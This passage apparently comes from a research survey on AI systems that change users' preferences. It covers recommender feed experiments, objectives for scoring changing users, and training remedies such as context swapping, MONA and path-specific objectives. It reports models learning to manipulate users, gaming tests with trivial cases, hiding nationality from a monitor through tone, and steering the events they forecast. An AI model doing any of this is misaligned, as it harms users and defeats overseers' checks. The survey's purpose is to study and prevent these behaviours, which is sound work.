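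They tested the method on 10,000 simulated ten-step histories, where they could compare its estimates with the true values. The network predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation using the simulation's true rules, even when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong. It was less accurate in estimating how much a recommender would manipulate users. Judged by users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender in the previous section had a true score of −0.08, but the network estimated 1.28. The method still ranked this recommender below one trained with a penalty on preference shifts.

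Researchers could check the predicted choices of real users but not their predicted preferences. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The feed experiments have since measured effects on political attitudes, which is a related but different quantity.

### Does changing users pay, and did recommenders learn it?

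Platforms largely rank content by predicted engagement. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky in which chronological and diversified feeds exposed users to less toxic content than an engagement-based feed did. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalization with a reward for engagement divided audiences further and increased consumption of extreme content.

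Only training that counts later engagement can reward a system for changing users. Pinterest has tested such training, and Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that used reinforcement learning and improved real-world performance. Such training rewards changing users only if they engage more afterwards, and there is little evidence that they do.

Engagement rose when Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, but the posts it showed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the posts themselves may explain the increase. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings made users less polarized, yet time on X went up. That result would be surprising if X's own ranking had maximized time by polarizing people,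 although X may be maximizing something else.

None of the experiments above used a cleaner test, which would give two groups different feeds for some months, then reset the recommender's record of each user and give both groups the same feed. If the groups still differed in engagement, the difference would come from the users.

No field evidence confirms or refutes the claim that a recommender learned to change users because doing so increased its reward. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, but an earlier study had found a similar tilt under the platform's previous owners. Such a tilt can come from an owner's preferences or from what current users already click on, even if the system gains nothing from users' later opinions. To test the claim, researchers would need to retrain the same recommender with its influence on users removed, as the definition of exploited tampering requires.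 Outsiders can rearrange a feed in the browser, but they cannot retrain the recommender. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that the capacity to run experiments inside a live platform is concentrated in the platforms themselves.

The recommenders in these studies that used language models show that a system can change people without learning to do so. All five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, and the extension that Piccardi and colleagues built, used classifiers based on language models to score or select posts. Both sets of rankers shifted attitudes, but the researchers chose what to promote or demote, and no training process rewarded the models for the shift.

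## Whose preferences count when preferences change

Experiments on social media feeds can measure how much people's attitudes change, but not whether the change wronged anyone. The causal definition of user tampering can't settle that question either, because it also covers a recommender that prepares a beginner to enjoy harder chess articles. To object to a change in someone's preferences, we have to decide which preferences to judge it by, and the change may have altered those too.

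*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) starts with a user with health problems who asks an AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, the user tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If training rewards the assistant for the user's later satisfaction, it may learn that soothing the user's worries works better than encouraging good habits. The user could end up content with a diet that would once have horrified them.

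### Several scores for the same event

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It differs from an ordinary Markov decision process in two ways:

- The transition function, P(s′, u′ | s, u, a), covers the user state u as well as the state s of the outside world, so an action a can change both together.
- There is a separate reward function R_u for each user state. R_u(s, a, s′) is the score that the user, when in state u, would give to the event.

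A user in state u can score any event, including one that happens while they are in a different state. For example, a sober person can say how friends should treat them when they are drunk, and may give a different answer once drunk.

A designer could treat u as part of the state and use one ordinary reward function, but that function gives each event a single number, so the designer must first decide whose score to use. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such decision can be expressed as an ordinary Markov decision process, if the state records the whole history and the reward arrives at the end. Their model therefore adds nothing once the designer has chosen how to score events, but it makes that choice explicit.

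A policy is optimal with respect to a user state u if it has the highest expected total of R_u. A process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every state the user could reach.

### The conspiracy example

At each step in the main example, the system can either show the user conspiracy theories, which puts the user in an influenced state for the next step, or do nothing, which returns the user to their natural state.

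| Action | Score from the natural user | Score from the influenced user |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

The natural user wants the system never to show conspiracy content, even if they later become a conspiracy theorist, while the influenced user wants the system always to show it. No policy is best by both standards, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

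Suppose the user starts in the natural state, and the system's reward for each event is the score the user gives it at the time. The first conspiracy video earns −100 and each later one earns +100. Over two steps, the videos earn a total of 0, while doing nothing would earn 20. Over three steps, the videos earn 100 and doing nothing earns 30, and each further step adds 90 to the videos' lead. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn the user into a conspiracy theorist.

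Defending this scoring by saying that the user gains more than they lose assumes that scores from the two states are on the same scale and that satisfaction adds up over time. Carroll and colleagues answer this defense with another example, in which the natural user scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while the influenced user scores them 25 and 20. In both states the user wants the system to do nothing. But over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the user nine times and then stopping earns 185, because the influenced user scores everything higher. The best policy by this standard therefore changes the user against their wishes in both states. Someone who takes the scores as a direct measure of happiness could accept this result, but then the system is no longer serving the user's preferences.

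### Keeping the initial preferences

A designer could score everything by the user's initial preferences. In the conspiracy example, showing three videos to a user who starts in the natural state would then score −300 in total, so the system would do nothing.

If the user is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives, the same rule makes it show conspiracy theories at every step. If the user somehow returned to the natural state, the system would steer them back to conspiracy theories. Regular retraining may not help, because a user kept in the influenced state will ask for the same thing again. In performative prediction, this is a stable point, like the alarming briefings in the first section. Carroll and colleagues give the more realistic example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might then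 encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

Scoring a system by the user's initial preferences doesn't remove its incentive to change the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but they would hate being one. A system that serves the original ambition pushes the person into poetry and keeps them there, even though the person, once a poet, gives each step a score of −10.

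Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model lock-in across a whole population. Each person has an assistant with a running estimate of that person's values, which it updates at rate λ. The assistant pulls the person towards the estimate with strength α, while experience pulls them with strength w towards the values that suit current conditions. If those conditions move at a steady speed v, and we leave out random variation and differences between neighbours, the equations imply that the person's values trail behind by

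(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

With α at 0.3 and λ at 0.1, people lag four times as far behind as they would without an assistant. If the assistant updates fully at every step, so that λ is 1, they lag only 1.3 times as far. People keep trusting an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. The model supports assistants that adapt quickly, but it assumes that some set of values suits the conditions best. The conspiracy example has no such set of values, and an assistant that adapted quickly would follow the user into the conspiracy theory.

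### Eight ways to score a changing user

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each would do in three examples, starting from the natural user and the ambitious would-be poet. In the third, serving ordinary news counts as doing nothing, while clickbait scores high immediately but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later scores.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Conspiracy theories | Would-be poet | Clickbait |
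|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Shows them | Leaves alone | Only at the last step |
| Final reward | The user at the end, for every event | Shows them | Pushes into poetry | Avoids it |
| Initial reward | The user at the start, for every event | Avoids them | Pushes into poetry | Uses it |
| Natural-shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the system | Avoids them | Pushes into poetry | Uses it |
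| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, but the system may not alter how the user develops | Avoids them | Leaves alone | Avoids it |
| Myopic reward | The present user, for the next event only | Avoids them | Pushes into poetry | Uses it |
| Privileged reward | The user in one state that the designer selects | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |
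| ParetoUD | The user in every reachable state | Avoids them | Leaves alone | Avoids it |

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to manipulate. Even with a single step, showing the conspiracy video earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10, because the person judges the video after it has changed their preferences. This objective is attractive because people often judge an experience better in hindsight, but that holds only if the experience has not corrupted their judgment.

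Natural-shifts reward accounts for how people would change without the system. The 2022 recommender study that penalized preference shifts used a version of it. This reward treats a person's development without the system as good enough, so it gives the system no reason to help them develop better than they would have alone. It also fails the would-be poet, who would have kept the ambition without the system, so the system serves that ambition.

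Privileged reward works if the designer selects the right state. Some philosophers propose an ideal state in which the person is fully informed, calm and impartial. But no one can put a user into that state to collect ratings, and to decide what it would contain, the designer must again choose which preferences count.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if, for every reachable u, its expected total R_u is at least as high as that of doing nothing. Among such policies, the system picks one that cannot be improved for the user in one state without making it worse for the user in another. For example, someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher would regard staying stuck as the worst outcome, whichever career they ended up in. The system may then encourage either career, without having to compare the size of a cook's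 scores with the size of a teacher's.

The drawback is that an objection from any reachable state can block a policy, even if only manipulation could produce that state. For example, if conspiracy videos could turn a user against doctors, that possible future user's objections would stop the system from giving health advice that the present user wants.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only objectives in the table that avoid objectionable influence in all three examples whatever the designer's views, and they do so by having the system do nothing. Each of the others permits harmful influence in at least one example. The examples rule out all eight objectives as general solutions, but testing eight objectives on a few invented examples can't prove that no better one exists.

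### Long and short horizons

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about real-time reward for finite processes without chance events, in which the user has two states. The user starts in one state, a particular action at a reachable point moves them to the other, and they can never go back. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy changes the user when the horizon is long enough. Changing the user sacrifices a fixed amount of reward, while the gain grows with every step that follows.

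The subscriber in the first section meets these conditions. Ten days of alarming briefings score ten fewer rating points in total than ten days of calm ones, and each later day scores one point more. Without discounting, changing the subscriber therefore produces a higher total rating over any horizon longer than 20 days. The theorem does not cover the conspiracy example, because doing nothing restores the natural user, but the example's totals follow the same pattern.

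Shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time for faster influence to make up for any reward lost at first. But it also excludes delayed harm. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait because the user's disillusionment comes later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and they warn that a longer horizon could make it worthwhile to build addictive habits. There may be no safe way to adjust the horizon. In one example they construct, influence is worthwhile only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

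### The same numbers with a different story

Most readers will feel that the natural user is the right judge in the conspiracy example. Carroll and colleagues test this intuition with a second example that uses the same numbers. A tired user is lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge the user to exercise, which leaves them energized, or do nothing, which leaves them tired. The tired user scores a nudge −100, while the energized user scores it +100 and wants the nudges to continue even on days when they will be too tired to welcome them.

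Many people would now side with the changed user. But the actions, transitions and scores are the same as in the conspiracy example, so an objective based only on these numbers must recommend the same thing in both cases. It cannot permit nudging the tired user off the couch without also permitting the conspiracy videos. A tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to love reading could fit the same numbers.

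One could object that the scores must be wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, the natural user should score it far enough below −100 to outweigh all the later gains. But the influenced user could then raise their own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. One could also reject the intuition about the trainer and regard the nudge as paternalistic, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. But their argument requires only one pair of stories with the same scores and different right answers, and it would be surprising if there were none.

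They also concede that the argument depends partly on what the model leaves out, such as how an influence works or what the user thinks of being influenced. A designer could add information of this kind, and most replies to the argument propose doing so.

### Asking the user before and after

Some proposals rely mostly on the scores. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person later judges themselves better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge may have changed that judgment. He proposed that the person should approve both before and after the nudge, a condition that ParetoUD extends to many steps. Applied to the scores in the two stories, Paul and Sunstein's test permits both the conspiracy videos and the trainer's nudge, while Pettigrew's forbids both.

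Pettigrew has also argued that people facing a choice that will change them should weigh the values of their past, present and future selves. If a system did this with fixed weights in the conspiracy example, it would show the videos whenever the influenced self had more than about 35% of the weight. The numbers don't determine the right weight, and the threshold would be the same for the trainer.

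### Judging the process

Many definitions of manipulation concern how an influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, in contrast to rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* sorts the criteria in earlier work into four groups and finds difficulties with each:

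- *Incentive* means that changing the person raises the system's reward. But a system with random parameters could manipulate someone by chance without having an incentive.
- *Intent* means that the system selects an action through some kind of planning about its effects. One test is to alter how the system's actions affect people and see whether its behaviour adapts. Other definitions depend on what the system expects to happen, which is hard to read from a neural network.
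- *Covertness* means that the person is unaware of the attempt to change them. People may misunderstand how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes.
- *Harm* means that the person is worse off than they would have been without the action. This requires a baseline, and some manipulation may do good. Opt-out forms for organ donation greatly increase registrations, partly because people tend to stay with the default.

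A process test judges how a preference was changed, not the preference that results, and many people would consider that the right approach. It can separate the two stories if the conspiracy videos deceive and the trainer only sends a plain reminder. But if the trainer invented a health warning, and the user adopted a conspiracy theory after reading its defenders openly and at length, the trainer's influence would fail the test and the user's change of mind would pass.

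The rational persuasion test is harder to apply when a system selects what people read. A briefing assistant could send only accurate, well-argued articles and still choose them for their effect on later ratings. Each article would count as rational persuasion, but the selection as a whole might not.

The online essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* uses a different process test, calling a change of values illegitimate if the person could not direct its course or correct it along the way. This test explains why being steered by an unseen ranking seems worse than taking a class. But people sometimes choose a change because they won't be able to turn back, such as entering a treatment programme that is hard to leave early.

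### Preferences about preferences

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that some users welcome the changes a recommender causes, and that "causal analysis alone won't cut it" to tell which changes are welcome. Ashton and Franklin suggest also looking at *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also have preferences about how they change, and usually prefer learning something for themselves to having someone else try to change them.

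Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should ask for consent before it serves something that would change the user, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. This could distinguish the two stories, because the tired user may not want a nudge now but may want to become someone who exercises, while the natural user does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. The process of Carroll and colleagues can't represent this difference directly, because R_u scores events in the world, not changes in the user's state. They suggest adding scores for those changes.

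Consent has limits because the system has to predict how an item will change the user before it can ask for consent, and the user has to understand that prediction. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as a serious illness, change people in ways they cannot fully assess beforehand. Consent given once can also bind the user later, as with the instruction to refuse fast food, and someone must then decide whether the user may withdraw it.

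The more basic objection is that a system could change meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin admit this and say nobody knows how easy it would be. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. The economist David George similarly argues that a person's second-order preferences can still serve as a standard if they don't change along with the first-order ones. In the conspiracy example both change, so the influenced user wants the videos and also wants to go on receiving them after any change of mind.

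Appealing to even higher-order preferences only repeats the problem. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Ashton, Franklin and two colleagues describe the wish for one's preferences to be consistent as a third-order preference. They also point out that the usual conditions for an ideal judgment, such as full information and time to reflect, are themselves meta-preferences. A designer who relies on ideal judgment must therefore still decide whose standards to use.

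*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses meta-preferences to limit which policies a system may follow while it pursues an estimate of the user's well-being. The limits can cover how far the system may change the user's beliefs or what the user cares about. This is probably safer than rewarding the system for satisfying meta-preferences, which would give it an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. The designer must still decide when to update the limits. If the limits follow the user's current meta-preferences, the system could gain more freedom by making those meta-preferences less restrictive. If the limits never change, the user stays bound by their initial meta-preferences even after those change.

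Even when nothing is trying to influence people, it can be hard to tell which changes in their preferences to respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral choices shift over time. An AI system should follow a later choice if it reflects careful thought, but wait for more answers if the person has not yet settled on a view. The system cannot tell which is the case from the choices alone.

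### Performative prediction has a single loss

Performative prediction avoids these disputes because it uses one loss function throughout. The theory treats people as a source of data, and their reactions matter only through their effect on the loss. If a deployed model turns its users into conspiracy theorists and then predicts their clicks more accurately, its performative risk falls. Neither the theory nor the measure of performative power has a term for whether the users wanted to change or are glad they did.

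This is not a defect when a model forecasts traffic, because the forecast doesn't change what drivers want. It matters when researchers use the theory to explain harm to people's values, as the essay on illegitimate value change does. The essay argues that firms with performative power will push people towards simpler and more predictable preferences. In a comment, one reader objected that a system might instead gain from making people less predictable, if their new preferences brought it more reward. The reader added that the emphasis on firms is misleading, since even a wholly benevolent designer would not know which changes to permit. The essay's author largely agreed, and replied that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction and commercial incentives together.

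Carroll and colleagues also criticize performative prediction for looking only one step ahead, which they say limits it to representing one of their eight objectives. This criticism is fair for the basic theory, although extensions with memory can follow a population for longer. Even with memory, the question of whose evaluation to use remains. A developer could replace prediction error with a loss that measures users' dissatisfaction, and retraining might then converge to a stable model. But the developer would first have to choose between measuring dissatisfaction by the preferences users had before deployment and by those they have afterward, and in the conspiracy example these choices lead to opposite results.

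## When a training method learns to influence users

A system that would gain by changing its users may never learn to do so. In the first section's example, alarming briefings benefit the system only after ten days, so a learner that credits each briefing with that day's rating alone will normally keep its briefings calm. Developers often rely on this short-sightedness, sometimes without realizing it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how changing the training method can remove it without any change to the reward.

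"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A news recommender can change who uses it, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. It can also change what a given person clicks on, since people find a false story more believable once they have seen it. Snow changes the inputs of a crash predictor trained on summer data, but that shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow. Some auto-induced shifts are desirable, as when a good collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the collisions it warns of.

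### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, that learner would come to behave that way more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of learnable user tampering roughly matches a present incentive, and their definition of exploited tampering roughly matches a pursued one. Whether an incentive is revealed depends on the training method, which neither definition isolates.

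This makes it hard to tell why a recommender doesn't influence its users. Its training may hide the incentive to do so, or the model may be too small or too briefly trained to respond to an incentive that its training reveals. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should respond to any incentive its training reveals.

In the first test, a predictor guesses two random numbers each round. Both average zero, and the loss is squared error, so the intended guess is zero for each. But if the guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose each number normally has a variance of one. Guessing zero for both then gives an average loss of 2 per round. If the predictor instead guesses just above 0.5 for the second number every round, its lower accuracy on that number adds about 0.25 to the loss, but the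 first number no longer varies in the next round, so the average loss falls to about 1.25.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point in the current round and subtracts a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The discount factor γ is set to zero, which means the agent should value only the current round's reward and defect. Defection is the good result because a cooperating agent is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances, much as a recommender might do to make a user more profitable later.

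### What an outer loop reveals

Learners trained only by ordinary gradient updates almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train in parallel. After a set interval, the method replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This selection among learners is an outer loop around the inner loop of gradient updates.

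With this outer loop, large populations often failed both tests, although each learner still trained myopically. Among the populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 tested in the prisoner's dilemma, failures were more common in larger populations and at shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate often, and selection then spreads its parameters.

The outer loop can reward influence because it scores learners over a longer period, but cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every round, so the longer period cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method also relies on a correlation between rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it plays under better conditions, scores higher and gets copied.

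The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning with γ at zero learned to mostly cooperate in 10 of 30 runs. The algorithm had recorded most of its defections after earlier defections and most of its cooperation after earlier cooperation, so the two actions looked about equally good. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions to get this result; otherwise, the algorithm always learned to defect. Still, a recommender could make the same mistake. If past alarming briefings have changed a subscriber, today's alarming briefing gets a high rating, and a myopic learner attributes the effect of the earlier ones to today's briefing.

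To test whether the unit tests predict anything, the researchers built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever the service shows them, and those who like what they see visit more often. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict clicks. In one version, 20 recommenders trained in parallel, and the outer loop selected among them for accuracy every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster in that version, but users' interests and the mix of users also drifted faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

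Some of this drift can occur without a hidden incentive. Simulated users grow to like what they see, so a recommender that reliably shows them their favourite topic will strengthen that taste. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the outer loop was associated with more drift than ordinary training, but at low accuracy it was associated with less. This is weaker evidence than the unit tests provide because drift itself raises accuracy, so recommenders with equal accuracy may differ in skill.

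### A/B tests as an outer loop

A developer may run an outer loop by hand without using population-based training. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one that gets better results. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, but the briefing example shows how such a test could act in the same way as population-based training.

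Suppose the developer has a calm version and an alarming version, each trained only on same-day ratings. The calm version gets a rating of 4 every day. The alarming version gets 3 for the first ten days and 5 from then on, because by then it has changed its subscribers. If the developer picks the version with the higher average over two weeks, it picks the calm one, because the alarming one averages only 3.57. Over 30 days the alarming version averages 4.33, so the developer picks that one instead. It also picks the alarming version if it runs a two-week test but counts only the second week, when that version averages 4.14. Training didn't reward either version for changing subscribers, but the developer rewards such changes when it picks a version by its average rating over time.

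An A/B test between two versions selects much less strongly than a population of 1,000. If versions differ at random in how much they change users, and the differences follow a bell curve, the better of two is about 0.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. Frequent testing can make up for this because small gains add up over many releases. But when a company releases a new version every few hours, as Cursor does, users have little time during each test to change in ways that raise a version's score. Long tests and delayed measurements therefore seem more worrying, although companies have good reasons to use them, such as catching clickbait.

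OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o is only partly an example of a training method learning to influence users. Flattery pleases people immediately, so the model could have done well in the trial without changing any users.

### Cutting the link to later reward

The proposed remedies for recommenders and agents intervene at different places between an action and its reward.

| Remedy | What it cuts | What remains |
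|---|---|---|
| Context swapping | A learner's benefit from users it changed earlier | Changes that favour every learner of the same kind |
| Myopic training | Credit for later rewards | Quick influence, and any outer loop |
| Myopic training with an overseer's approval | Credit for later outcomes | Influence within one step, or on the overseer |
| Path-specific objectives | Reward that comes through the user state | Side effects on users |
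| Fixed preference model | The effect of a changed user on the score | Errors in the model, and outdated preferences |
| Penalty on preference shift | Nothing, but it makes the shift more costly | Any shift worth more than the penalty |

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that each learner moves on before it can benefit from its own changes. In the unit tests, this reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

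Swapping did not help in the toy news service. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuited to this setting because the copies drift apart, so the best recommendation eventually differs between them. Farquhar and colleagues, who reran the simulation for their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, add that each learner eventually returns to the same copies, which weakens the incentive without removing it. In their runs, swapping at first slowed learning, which reduced the drift in users' interests. Later it improved accuracy, and interests drifted further than they had without swapping.

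The briefing example suggests another difficulty, because a taste for alarm benefits only alarming versions, whereas cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma benefits whichever learner comes next and so gives no learner an advantage. Suppose the company swaps subscribers between the two versions every day, and ten alarming days in total are enough to give someone a taste for alarm. After about 20 days, all subscribers will have acquired it, and from then on the alarming version earns 5 and the calm one 2.

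Developers often can't swap language models between groups of users, because a single model serves everyone and can't be moved away from the people it has changed. If the product keeps notes on each user, those notes stay with the user when the model is replaced, so the next model reads what the previous one wrote.

Myopic training avoids the need for several environments, but the unit tests show that setting γ to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour. With language models, the developer also has to decide how long a step is. If one rating at the end of a conversation counts towards every message in it, training can reward an early message for making the user more likely to give a high rating later. Even strictly myopic training only withholds a reward for long plans, and a language model may already have learned from human text how to carry them out.

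### Foresight from an overseer

Myopic training also gives up useful planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to restore it without restoring the incentive, using a method called *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Each action earns its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer doesn't observe the action's consequences before making this estimate. Using a causal influence diagram, the researchers prove that the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward. It still has such an incentive on the present approval, so it can gain by misleading the overseer.

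The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned a lower reward but wrote better code.

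In another setting, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. In one case it described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality found none. With MONA, nationality made no difference to the decisions. The third setting was a small grid world in which the agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. It learned to do so only when it was trained to maximize reward over enough future steps.

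The short horizon seems to account for most of the effect in the loan experiment. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the results hardly changed. None of the experiments involves changing a person, and the two with language models last only two steps. The experiments are relevant to user tampering because both involve an early action that improves the score of a later one.

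The guarantee also depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval, the agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to that signal. For the briefing assistant, someone would therefore have to judge a briefing beforehand instead of basing approval on subscribers' reactions over the following week.

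An agent trained this way will not learn plans whose value the overseer cannot see, even excellent ones. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They expected this drawback to outweigh the benefit for the systems of early 2025, and they acknowledge that the method does not prevent flattery, which works in a single step.

Long tasks make it harder to decide how much work should count as one step. If a whole day of coding is one step, the agent can do anything within that day to improve its final score, and MONA offers no protection. If every message or command is a step, the overseer may have to judge thousands of them. The notes an assistant stores are especially hard to approve, since one short line can affect its behaviour for months.

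### Scoring as if the user had not changed

Path-specific objectives allow an agent to plan ahead but exclude any reward that it obtains by changing the user. The developer first marks part of the environment as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to define a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs might qualify. The developer also chooses a default action ā. The score of an action a is then

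the expected total reward after a, if u develops as it would have after ā.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes that path for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent evaluates each plan as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing, and it takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It has no incentive to move the person or to keep them where they are.

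Over 30 days, alarming briefings earn 130 rating points and calm ones earn 120. If the default is a calm briefing, the alarming plan's path-specific score is only 90, because the calculation leaves the subscriber's tastes as they were, and the assistant remains calm. But if the developer uses an already alarming assistant as the default, the alarming plan scores 130 again and the calm one drops to 80, so the method can protect users only if the default is trustworthy.

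The method guarantees that no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state remains. In the toy news service, three ways of estimating the default all slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time. The drift continued because even random recommendations change the simulated users' interests. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where side effects are unlikely to be harmful, which they say is hard to prove.

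The score is also hard to compute. For effects that take more than one step, no experiment can measure it without further assumptions, so the developer has to simulate the user. With a chatbot, each of the user's replies contains both information about the task and signs of how the conversation has already influenced them. The developer would have to generate the replies an uninfluenced user would have written, and then the notes the assistant would have made from them.

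Scoring by a fixed preference model is a special case, in which the default is that the user never changes. It is easier to do because the developer needs only a record of the user at the start. But a fixed score can still lead a system to change people, as with the would-be poet, and it becomes more outdated the longer an assistant serves someone. Training over many turns also gives the assistant more chances to reach conversations that the preference model misjudges.

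Penalties are meant to outweigh the incentive to influence users, but they don't remove it. In their 2022 recommender study, Carroll and colleagues added two terms to the engagement objective and weighted all three equally. One term values the user's choices by their initial preferences, and the other by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, rather than by their current preferences.

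| Recommender | Engagement | Valued by initial preferences | Valued by preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

The penalty made the long-term recommender far better by both standards other than engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which leaves engagement lower than with the unpenalized myopic recommender. A company might reasonably question whether to train for the long term at all. The penalty worked nearly as well when the recommender trained only on a user model learned from logs. The three scores totaled 15.52, compared with 16.05 when it trained on the true simulated users.

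A conversation with a chatbot has no list of items from which to infer a user's preferences, and it can change the user's beliefs about the world as well as their tastes. If the developer measures the shift separately in each session, an assistant with memory can also influence a user slightly every day without being penalized for the cumulative change.

### Forecasters that steer events

A forecaster may be rewarded only for accuracy and able to influence events only through its forecast. The usual argument for rewarding accuracy assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. When the assumption fails, as in the housing example, rewarding accuracy also rewards the forecaster for making events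 more certain.

Suppose that when a model forecasts a 70% chance of an event, the true probability is exactly 70%, and that each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true probability by a quarter of a point. Raising the forecast to 71% makes the true probability 70.25%. The forecast is then off by three quarters of a point, which adds less than 0.0001 to the expected squared error. But the event has also become more predictable, which reduces the expected squared error by about 0.001. Near an accurate forecast, a small exaggeration adds very little error, while the gain from steering the event grows in proportion to the exaggeration.

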